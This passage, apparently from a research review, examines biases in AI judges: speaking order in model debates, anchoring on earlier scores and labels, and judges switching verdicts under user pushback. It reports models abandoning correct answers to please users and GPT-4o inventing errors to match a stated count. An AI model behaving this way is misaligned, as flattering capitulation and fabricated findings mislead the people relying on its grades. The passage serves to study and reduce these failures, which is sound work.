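The stronger model's influence fell from 79.84 per cent when it spoke first to 58.83 per cent when it spoke last, and the group's accuracy fell from 68.78 to 66.43 per cent. Alone, the stronger models averaged 62.32 per cent accuracy and the weaker ones 41.29 per cent, so the group was more accurate than the stronger model alone in either order.

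The effect on accuracy is much smaller than on influence. About 45 per cent of the questions, or some 360 per combination, counted towards influence, so a difference of 21 points is about 75 questions. Accuracy changed by only about 19 questions. Winning an argument does not improve the result when both opening answers are wrong, and it makes the result worse when the weaker model is right.

Speaking first also gave a model a larger advantage in influence when the two models were closer in ability. That advantage shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra percentage point between their solo accuracies. This is a concern for panels of judges, which often consist of models of similar strength. The difference in accuracy between the two speaking orders did not change detectably with the gap in ability.

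However, when the stronger model spoke last, it faced two copies of the same weaker model, which had probably already agreed with each other. It faced no majority when it spoke first. Its loss of influence could therefore come partly from being outnumbered, not only from speaking last. A weak-strong-weak order would help separate these explanations, because the stronger model would have heard only one opponent in the first round. The results may also not apply to judges who compare two essays, because the questions had fixed correct answers.

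### Making the late speaker stubborn

Xu, Hooi and Qiao then kept the stronger model in last place and tried to restore its influence by adding a personality description to the prompt. One set of descriptions varied agreeableness, meaning how readily a participant accommodates others' views.

| Change to the prompt | Stronger model's influence, in points | Group's accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
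| Stronger model less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Stronger model more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weaker models more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Weaker models less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |

Making the stronger model less agreeable recovered a little under half of its lost influence and about 70 per cent of the lost accuracy. Also making the weaker models more agreeable raised the stronger model's influence further, from 68.38 to 71.43 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 68.08 to 67.23 per cent. The weaker models apparently had useful contributions to make, and made fewer of them when instructed to be more agreeable.

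Prompts that varied extraversion had a less regular effect. Prompting the weaker models for either high or low extraversion increased the stronger model's influence, while prompting the stronger model for either reduced it. The most consistent effect was on length, with extraverted participants generally writing longer remarks.

To use the personality prompt in grading, the designer has to know in advance which judge is better, and a judge told to resist may also resist a good argument. If the designer does know, letting the better judge speak first is simpler, and in this experiment it raised accuracy slightly more than the prompt did.

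A first speaker's influence may also fade in a longer discussion. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had copies of Llama 3.2 play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tested all six speaking orders. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated the attitude in each remark. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three speakers leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, after ten rounds, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral speaker had opened. Unlike a judge comparing two answers, though, these speakers had political identities to return to. A peer discussion of four turns may also end before an early influence fades.

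### Debates before a separate judge

In other systems, the speakers argue but do not decide. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, reports that 39.1 per cent of the systems it covers leave the decision to a designated judge, which usually reads the whole debate. The survey covers debates used for many purposes, not only grading.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found an advantage for the second debater in sequential debates. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. The second debater read the opener's argument before replying, and so also had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 debates. If order made no difference, the second debater would have won about 145 of them, but it won significantly more in five of the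 six pairings.

The position each debater defended may explain much of this result. The opener chose its position, and the second debater had to take the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge, which the experimenters had written to conflict with the model's own beliefs. Openers tended to choose the position this judge would like, but the real judge was told to be objective and did not share the described opinions. Many openers were therefore defending a view they would otherwise have rejected, and models in these experiments were less persuasive when they did this.

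Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the other model opening, but this does not fully separate the effect of speaking order from that of the position defended. If both models chose the same position, whichever model opened defended it and the other got the alternative. On average, the judge chose the same position in 85.9 per cent of the sequential debates on a given question, so the position clearly mattered a great deal. The second debater's advantage could come from having the last word, the easier position, or both.

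In one experiment, by contrast, human judges favoured the side that spoke first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. In debates whose arguments the experimenters had not manipulated, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent.

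This result may also reflect differences in difficulty between the stories. There were only four, and the order of the sides was fixed within each, with the correct side opening in two and replying in the other two. Among the people who explained their choices, accuracy ranged from 29 per cent on the hardest story to 72 per cent on the easiest. The difference between 63 and 41 per cent could therefore arise if the correct side happened to open in the easier stories. Showing each story in both orders would help with this problem, but adding participants would not.

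### Early influence and the last word

There are good reasons to expect an advantage from speaking either early or late. An early speaker decides what the others respond to. If it raises one flaw in an answer, later speakers may spend their turns on that flaw and overlook a worse one. A late speaker knows more about the other side's case and can answer it without facing a reply. Its remarks are also the last thing a judge reads.

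Whether speaking first or last helps more may depend on who decides. In a peer discussion, the follower votes, so an opening that changes the follower's mind also changes a vote. Carro and colleagues' prompts forbade debaters to concede, so the opener could win only by convincing the judge, who also read the opponent's reply. This would explain why speaking first helps in peer discussions and why speaking last might help in judged debates, but no experiment described here has changed only who decides.

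*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) shows mathematically that, in a simplified model of debate, the second debater has an advantage because a debater who knows that no reply is coming can make bolder claims. This advantage is also a warning sign, because if the results of the two speaking orders differ by $\delta$ when both sides argue as well as they can, the debate's error is at least $\delta/2$.

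The same arithmetic applies to grades. Suppose a discussion gives an essay 8 points when judge A speaks first and 6 points when judge B does. Whatever the right score is, at least one of these results is off by at least one point. A large difference between the two orders therefore shows that the discussion is unreliable, even when nobody knows the right score. The discussion can still be unreliable when the difference is small, because both orders can lead to the same mistake.

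### Separating the causes

An experimenter can measure one part of the effect, that of a remark's place on the page, by rearranging the remarks without changing them, as Zhang and colleagues did. This works only if the speakers wrote their remarks without seeing one another's. In a sequential debate, the second speaker refers to the first speaker's remarks, so the exchange would make no sense in reverse, as Carro and colleagues point out.

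Comparing sequential with simultaneous turns shows the combined effect of reading the other side first and having the last word. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the last word by giving the opener an extra final turn in half the discussions. If the follower's advantage moves to the opener, it came from speaking last. If the follower keeps it, the likelier cause is reading the opener's case before taking a position. In any design, each judge or debater should defend each position equally often from each place in the speaking order, or the strength of the position will look like an effect of order.

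Rotating the leader is the simplest remedy. Like randomizing the order of answers, it evens out the advantage of leading over many pairs but not within a single discussion. In Li and colleagues' discussions between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, choosing the leader at random gave an accuracy of 0.731, almost exactly halfway between the accuracies with each model as the fixed leader. Running every discussion twice, once with each leader, is more informative because it shows which verdicts depend on the order.

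When judges take turns simultaneously, as in the ChatEval variant, none of them speaks first, but each reader still sees the remarks in some order. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that their model judges sometimes chose the same position in the prompt even after the experimenters swapped the arguments. The system should therefore also shuffle the remarks for each reader. Shuffling prevents one participant from always having the best place, but it should not be expected to make the verdicts more accurate, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed orders.

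Zhang and colleagues instead tried to use the bias towards later views. Since nobody knows the correct answer in advance, they put the answer with the most agreement last. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 70.4 to 72.0 per cent, well below the 81.8 per cent it reached when the experimenters put the correct views last. On a panel of judges, this method would give extra weight to the majority view, even when it is wrong.

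Simultaneous turns also delay criticism. A judge cannot respond to another judge's mistake until the next round, and nobody can respond to a new claim made in the last round. A sequential discussion avoids some of this delay, but checking it for effects of both answer order and speaking order takes four runs for each pair of answers, since both answer orders must be run with each judge leading.

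## Earlier scores as anchors

The scores a judge reads before writing its own may act as anchors, as numbers from a wheel of fortune did for the people Tversky and Kahneman tested. Changing the order of the answers or speakers does not remove these scores. In a discussion, they come from the other judge. A judge working alone may also see earlier scores, because some systems send a weak answer back for revision and leave its first grade in the prompt.

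### A low score from an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote the texts to be competent but not exceptional. The judges scored them from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. Each text appeared in three conditions:

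- *Baseline (C0).* The judge saw the task, the answer and the rubric.
- *Revision (C1).* The prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- *Prior score (C2).* The prompt described the answer as a revision and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the experimenters drew at random from 0 to 3.99.

The judges were not told that the prior score was random. It was always below 4 because an accepted answer would not normally come back for revision. Each model graded every text 100 times in each condition at four temperature settings. Of the resulting 192,000 attempted gradings, 185,271 produced a usable score.

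The total effect is the difference between the mean scores $\mu$ with the prior score and at baseline, and it splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{C2-C0} = \mu_{C2} - \mu_{C0} = (\mu_{C1} - \mu_{C0}) + (\mu_{C2} - \mu_{C1})$$

The first bracket is the effect of calling the answer a revision, and the second is the effect of everything else the prior-score condition adds. If the judges ignored earlier evaluations, the total would be zero.

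| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
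| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B the interval barely excludes zero. The increases in acceptance for the last two Llama models are within the margin of error.

The experiment used only 20 texts, so it is less general than the number of gradings suggests. Repeating a grading 100 times makes the mean very precise only for that text. Claude's wide interval shows that its drop varied a lot from text to text. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by only 0.05 points for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of task.

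Another possible explanation is that scores near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline mean from 3 up to 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.23, so the limited room to rise cannot explain the whole effect.

### The presence of a score and its size

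If a prior score pulls the new score towards itself, a prior score of 1 should lower it more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined this in GPT-4.1 with one creative-writing text, chosen because the effect on it was strong. The mean score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score.

The experimenters could also see the probability GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible next piece of text, and so how close it came to writing a different digit. At baseline, the score had a 93 per cent chance of starting with a 5 and a 7 per cent chance of starting with a 4. With a prior score in the prompt, the chance of a 4 rose to practically 100 per cent, and it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like because the presence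 of a prior score mattered far more than its size. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted.

However, GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary that the same researchers used to test remedies. Each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points on average. A straight line with that slope gives a new score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1 and about 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9. Without any metadata, the mean was 4.25. The highest prior score had almost no effect, while the lowest lowered the new score by about 0.8 points, which is consistent with ordinary anchoring. Each pattern comes from only one text, so it is unclear which is more typical of GPT-4.1.

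The design also cannot isolate the effect of the number. The prior-score condition adds an attempt number and changes the metadata layout, so the second bracket in the formula combines the effects of several changes. A low prior score also implies that an earlier judge rejected the answer, which might make a judge more severe whatever the exact number. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest a matched prompt containing an irrelevant number. Adding high prior scores would also help, because an anchor of 4.9 should raise a score of 4.2, while a general reaction to the metadata would probably still lower it.

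Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, did vary only the number. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt stated that the passage had exactly two more errors than it really had, and another that it had exactly two fewer. The result can be expressed as an anchoring index:

$$A = \frac{\text{estimate after high anchor} - \text{estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

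The index is 0 for a model that ignores the anchor and 1 for a model that follows it completely. It was between 0.82 and 0.94 for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but about 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no error count. When the prompt gave a count of six, it reported the same error and invented five more.

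These figures probably overstate how strongly an earlier score would influence a model. Yang's prompt presented the number as a fact and told the model to find that many errors, so the model may have been following instructions, as Yang acknowledges. The Gemini models reported too few errors in every condition, so their low index isn't a sign of good proofreading.

### Earlier labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 samples from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow rules. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier built on Llama-3-8B had been right on 219 and wrong on 222.

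GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62 per cent of the classifier's 222 errors with no metadata and 22.97 per cent when the prompt mentioned a revision, but only 11.26 per cent when the prompt also showed the classifier's wrong label. It gave that label on 65.77 per cent of the samples without seeing it and on 81.53 per cent after seeing it. Because mentioning a revision did not reduce corrections by itself, and the verdicts moved towards the label shown, the label is a more likely cause of the drop than the rest of the metadata, although the design still cannot prove it.

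The experimenters showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the model's accuracy fell from 76.26 to 68.49 per cent. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these samples correctly at baseline, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18 per cent). A few of those verdicts might have changed anyway, and asking again without the label would have shown how many. But across all 219 samples, verdicts matching the wrong label rose from 25 to 41, and random changes should have moved verdicts away from that label as well as towards it.

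The grades a model gives to other people's work may also influence its later grades. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 student reports, either separately or one after another in a single conversation. The grades differed significantly between the two methods. Of the reports that human markers considered weak, separate grading placed 41.67 per cent in the bottom fifth, while two single-conversation sequences placed 33.33 and 25.00 per cent there. These percentages are consistent with 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, so the differences between them are weak evidence. The conversation contained the earlier exchanges in full, and their length may have affected the grading more than the grades in them did.

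A reference answer can have a similar influence. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that changing the reference answer in the prompt can shift scores, and recommends using one that deserves full marks.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. One was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, and the other was an instruction to work through each criterion with evidence before giving a score. They tested both on the summary already described and on the 219 samples with a wrong label.

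| Prompt | Summary score without metadata | Summary score with prior score | Change | Label accuracy without metadata | Label accuracy with wrong label | Correct verdicts moved to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 76.26% | 68.49% | 17 of 167 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 68.04% | 62.56% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | 74.43% | 74.43% | 7 of 163 |

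With the warning, a wrong label no longer lowered accuracy, though 7 correct verdicts still changed to match it. On the summary, however, the drop was slightly larger with the warning than without it. The warning did stop the new score from depending on the size of the prior score, so an experimenter who looked only at that relationship would have wrongly concluded that the bias was gone.

Even for labels, the warning only partly helped. Of the 222 samples the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 29.73 per cent when given no metadata and 22.52 per cent when given the wrong label.

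Step-by-step reasoning made the drop on the summary about 50 per cent larger. It also strengthened the dependence on the size of the prior score, to 0.51 points for each extra point. On the labels, its effect did not clearly differ from that of the unchanged prompt. It helped GPT-4.1 correct the classifier's errors, raising the correction rate to 36.94 per cent without metadata, but the rate fell back to 22.52 per cent when the wrong label was present.

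Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring in managerial decisions either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models such decisions with and without an irrelevant number. The answers of all seven, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, moved towards the number, by an average of 16 per cent of the answer scale. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced this shift by about 1.5 per cent of the scale, which was not statistically significant.

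### The first review

A meta-judge usually reads several verdicts, and the one at the top of the list might act as an anchor for the rest. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, examined this in academic peer review, where a meta-reviewer reads several reviews of a paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. They modelled the decision as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i s_i\right)$$

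where $s_i$ is the score in review $i$, $\xi_i$ is that review's weight and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. On 50 machine-learning papers, the first review had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's decisions and 0.193 in those of human committees.

This is weak evidence of anchoring. Fifty papers are too few to estimate the weights of several reviews precisely, and the reviews always appeared in the same order. If the first reviewer on the list was more thorough, a good meta-reviewer would give that review extra weight. The comparison with human committees helps a little, since they decided on the same papers, but they may not have read the reviews in that order. Shuffling the reviews would separate the effect of being listed first from the effect of the review itself.

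Chen and colleagues also had the model read the reviews one at a time and reconsider whenever a new review conflicted with its view. The weight of the first review fell to 0.221. This method changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

### Whether anchoring explains discussion

In a study by Song and colleagues, a strict judge and a lenient judge graded less accurately after discussion than a single judge did. The researchers thought the visible scores might have acted as anchors, or the strict role might have dominated the discussion. To test these explanations separately, they ran one version with the scores hidden and another with two neutral judges instead.

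They used 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries, and six models: GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. In each discussion, the same model played both judges. They measured error as

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - h_i)^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the judges' score for text $i$ and $h_i$ is the human score, so lower is better. They also measured how well the judges ranked the texts, with 1 meaning the same order as the human markers. The table gives averages over the six models. The means for the lenient judge alone come from adding the shifts in the paper's appendix to the human means.

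| Arrangement | Essays: error | Essays: ranking | Essays: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: ranking | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | – | – | 3.486 | – | – | 4.285 |
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.345 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.935 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.733 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.672 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.572 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.228 |
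| Strict and lenient judges discuss | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.900 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.831 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.767 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.667 |
| Two neutral judges discuss | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.249 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.964 |

Hiding the earlier scores raised the error on essays from 0.935 to 1.040, when it should have lowered it if visible scores had caused the extra error. The average gap between the judges' final scores also grew, from 0.176 to 0.385 points. The visible scores apparently drew the judges together, as anchors would, but this didn't make the grades too low. With the scores hidden, the mean grade fell almost to that of the strict judge alone. This may be because a list of faults without a score doesn't show how many points to deduct.

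Hiding the scores was an imperfect test. Song and colleagues replaced every number in the judges' reasons with a placeholder, which may have removed some evidence too. A phrase such as "very weak" would also still suggest a low score. The result varied between models. On the essays, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B became slightly more accurate when the scores were hidden.

Using two neutral judges removed about 70 per cent of the error that discussion had added on essays and nearly all of it on summaries, so the strict and lenient roles were the main reason the scores were too low. The roles do not fully explain the poorer ranking of the essays. The strict judge alone ranked them almost as well as the single judge (0.499 against 0.504), while the two neutral judges reached only 0.451 after discussion. The strict role mostly lowered the scores without changing their order, which is easy to correct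 by adding points to every score. Discussion changed the order even without the strict role, and that is harder to correct.

### How far the strict judge prevailed

If the strict and lenient judges had equal influence, their final mean should be about halfway between the means they give alone. For the essays, that midpoint is

$$\frac{2.733 + 3.572}{2} \approx 3.15$$

On the essays, the mean score after discussion was 2.90, 0.25 points below the midpoint of the two judges' means (3.15). On the summaries, it was 3.83, 0.12 points below the midpoint (3.95). Discussion left the essay scores only about a fifth of the way from the strict judge's mean to the lenient judge's, and the summary scores less than a third of the way.

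Some models also gave lower scores as the discussion went on. GPT-4o-mini's mean essay score dropped from 3.08 in the first round to 2.45 in the last, and Qwen3.5-27B's dropped from 2.76 to 2.32. Gemma-3-27B's mean stayed close to the human mean throughout.

Song and colleagues also paired different models and then swapped their roles. The error on essays was 1.143 with Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma-3-27B as the lenient one, and 0.746 with the roles reversed. When each model worked alone as the strict judge, Qwen's error was 1.055 and Gemma's was 0.584, so the error after each discussion was closer to that of its strict judge working alone.

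Compared with the single judge, the lenient instructions raised scores by 0.23 points on essays and 0.29 on summaries, while the strict instructions lowered them by 0.61 and 0.26. Song and colleagues write that the lenient instructions had only about a tenth of the effect of the strict ones, but they measured both effects from the human mean, which can make the lenient judge seem hardly lenient. On the summaries, the strict judge still prevailed even though the two sets of instructions shifted scores by about the same amount.

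The wording of the essay prompts may have contributed. After the first round, the strict judge was told that it *may* raise a score it had set too low, while the lenient judge was told to lower any high score it had given without evidence. The summary prompts were more even, and the final mean for summaries was closer to the midpoint. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so testing this explanation would require grading the same essays with evenly worded prompts.

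### When an earlier score is worth using

A judge that moves towards an earlier score is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose its own reading of an answer is $r$ and the earlier score is $a$, and that the two have independent errors with variances $v_r$ and $v_a$. A larger variance means a less reliable score. The best estimate is then

$$\hat{s} = \frac{v_a r + v_r a}{v_a + v_r}$$

If the judge's own score is 4, the earlier score is 2 and both are equally reliable, the best estimate is 3. If the earlier score has four times the variance of the judge's own, the best estimate is 3.6. If the earlier score is random, it should have no weight and the estimate stays at 4. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave judges random earlier scores, but the prompt presented them as real evaluations, so the judges could not detect that they were random. The results show that the judges' scores depended on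 the earlier ones, but not that they would still do so if the prompt identified the earlier scores as random.

In the compliance data, the classifier was right on 219 of the 441 samples. GPT-4.1's baseline results add up to 215 correct, made up of 48 samples the classifier got wrong and 167 it got right. The classifier's actual labels were therefore about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own verdicts, and giving them some weight would have been sensible. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measured the harm of giving weight to a wrong label but not the benefit of giving weight to a correct one.

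There is still reason to doubt that the judges weighed the prior scores sensibly. The prompt described the answer as a revision, so a score for an earlier version should have counted for less. In the creative-writing test, a prior score of 1 should also have lowered GPT-4.1's score more than a prior score of 3.9 did.

How much a model relies on an anchor may depend on what else it knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors when estimating known facts but followed them almost completely when estimating invented quantities, for which the anchor was the only information available. Bose points out that this is equally consistent with a rational use of evidence. Grading an essay falls somewhere between these cases, because the judge can read the essay but has no definite answer to recall.

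Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes a design that could separate sensible use of a number from anchoring on it. The experimenter gives the model the same number, described either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source, and calculates an anchoring index for each description. A model that weighs evidence should have a higher index for the reliable source and an index near 0 for the random one. In grading, this design would show whether a judge can disregard an earlier score when told the score is random.

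Even sensible use of an earlier score can distort a panel's grade. Suppose one judge gives an answer 2 points and a second judge would give it 4. If they work separately, the average is 3. If the second judge sees the first score and reasonably settles on 3, the average falls to 2.5, because the first judge's opinion now counts both directly and through the second judge. If the judges are two copies of the same model, they are also likely to make the same mistakes, so the earlier score adds less information than it seems to.

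The most direct way to keep a new verdict independent is to leave earlier scores and labels out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend. The system can store them separately. When judges discuss an answer, however, Song and colleagues' results give no reason to hide the scores if the judges still read each other's criticisms.

If a judge needs to see earlier evaluations, it can grade the answer first without them and then again with them. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. Six judges rated the same answers with and without a set of opinions on the question, which the researchers had written and attributed to six named people. The opinions moved the judges' ratings in different directions, so a single correction would not work for all judges, and the difference between the two grades has to be measured for each one.

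## When someone tells the judge which answer they prefer

A person who disagrees with a grade may tell the judge which answer should have won. Researchers study how this affects the verdict in three steps: the judge gives a verdict, a user or reviewer states the opposite preference, and the judge gives its verdict again. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change.

Some verdicts would change anyway, so the experiment needs a re-ask control, in which the judge answers again without seeing the preference. The effect of the preference is

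$$\Delta = P(\text{flip} \mid \text{preference stated}) - P(\text{flip} \mid \text{no preference stated})$$

If a judge changes its verdict on 30 per cent of items after an objection and on 8 per cent without one, the objection accounts for the difference of 22 percentage points.

Suppose a judge picks the short, correct answer about stale bread and a user disagrees. The user could state only a preference ("I'd choose Answer 2"), add confidence ("Answer 2 is obviously better") or give a reason ("Answer 2 also explains how to store bread"). Only the reason gives the judge something to check against the answers. Confidence may be evidence if the user knows the subject, but users who don't can sound just as confident. Each of these messages comes after the judge has chosen an answer, whereas Ma and colleagues put their claim about what most people prefer in the prompt from the start.

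### The same argument in two settings

Models often give in to users in conversation, yet they seem to do well as judges. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) investigated this apparent contradiction with eight models and 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice collections. For each model, they selected questions that another model had answered differently. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest. The other model's full reasoning served as the counter-argument.

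In the conversational version, the counter-argument arrived as a user's reply to the model's answer. In the side-by-side version, the same model saw the question, its own answer and the counter-argument in a single prompt and chose the more accurate response. Kim and Khashabi measured how often the model adopted the opposing answer:

$$\mathcal{F} = 100 \times \frac{\text{cases in which the model ends with the rebuttal's answer}}{\text{all cases}}$$

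They also calculated this percentage separately for when the model's first answer was right ($\mathcal{F}_c$) and when it was wrong ($\mathcal{F}_i$). They call these figures persuasion percentages, but the figures count every adoption of the opposing answer, including capitulations.

| Model | All cases: user's reply | All cases: side by side | Model was right: user's reply | Model was right: side by side |
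|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
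| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the counter-argument more often when it came from a user than when it appeared in a side-by-side prompt, although the overall difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. The Llama models changed most between the two settings. GPT-4o mini adopted the counter-argument more often in the side-by-side prompt, perhaps because of answer order. It tended to prefer the second of two summaries in *BayesJudge*'s swap tests, and Kim and Khashabi's description of the side-by-side prompt lists the counter-argument second.

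In the conversational setting of Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the answer under attack was visibly the model's own, but any resulting tendency to keep it was too weak to offset the effect of a user's reply. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested for such a tendency by planting a position that a model did not hold and attributing it to the model's own past judgment, to the user or to another AI. Models committed to the position far more often when it appeared to be their own, though the effect was much weaker in newer models.

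### Reasons and tone

Kim and Khashabi then varied what the user wrote. In three formal rebuttals, the user gave the other model's full reasoning, about half of it, or only its answer. In three casual ones, the user asked whether the model was sure and suggested another answer, pointed out where the two arguments diverged, or simply asserted what the answer should be. The table gives averages over the eight models.

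| Rebuttal | Adopted overall | Adopted when the model was right | Adopted when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal, partial reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Casual, "are you sure?" with another answer | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual, point of divergence | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% |
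| Casual, plain assertion | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Models accepted a rebuttal more often when it gave more reasoning, even if it was wrong. When the model's original answer was right and the rebuttal wrong, models accepted 16.4 per cent of rebuttals that gave only an answer and 45.2 per cent of those that gave full reasoning. Length alone does not explain this. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both arguments in 319 cases on a 25-point scale. Where the model changed its answer, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher on average than the original argument. Where the model kept its answer, the original scored 2.58 points higher. The models responded partly to quality, but not strongly enough to reject most of the bad arguments.

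The plain assertion contained no reasons and still won 84.5 per cent of the time. The formal answer-only rebuttal gave the model the same information but won 24.1 per cent of the time, so the wording made a large difference. Confidence may not be the only cause. The formal prompts included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account, and Kim and Khashabi's examples of casual prompts do not. A model could also read "The answer should be C" as a correction to accept rather than an opinion to assess.

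Later experiments do not show that greater confidence reliably has a greater effect on models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave models opposing opinions at three levels of confidence and found that the effect did not increase steadily with confidence. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found no reliable link between whether an argument used definite words such as "certainly" and whether eight models accepted it, although people found such arguments slightly more persuasive.

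### When giving way improves the grade

In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, every kind of rebuttal made the answers more accurate on average. The models started out right only about half the time, and they were readier to abandon wrong answers than right ones. Whether a real judge would benefit depends on how often it is right to begin with. If that share is $a$, and the objector always argues for the other answer in a pair where one answer is right, then accuracy changes by

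$$(1-a)\mathcal{F}_i - a\mathcal{F}_c$$

which is zero when

$$a = \frac{\mathcal{F}_i}{\mathcal{F}_i + \mathcal{F}_c}$$

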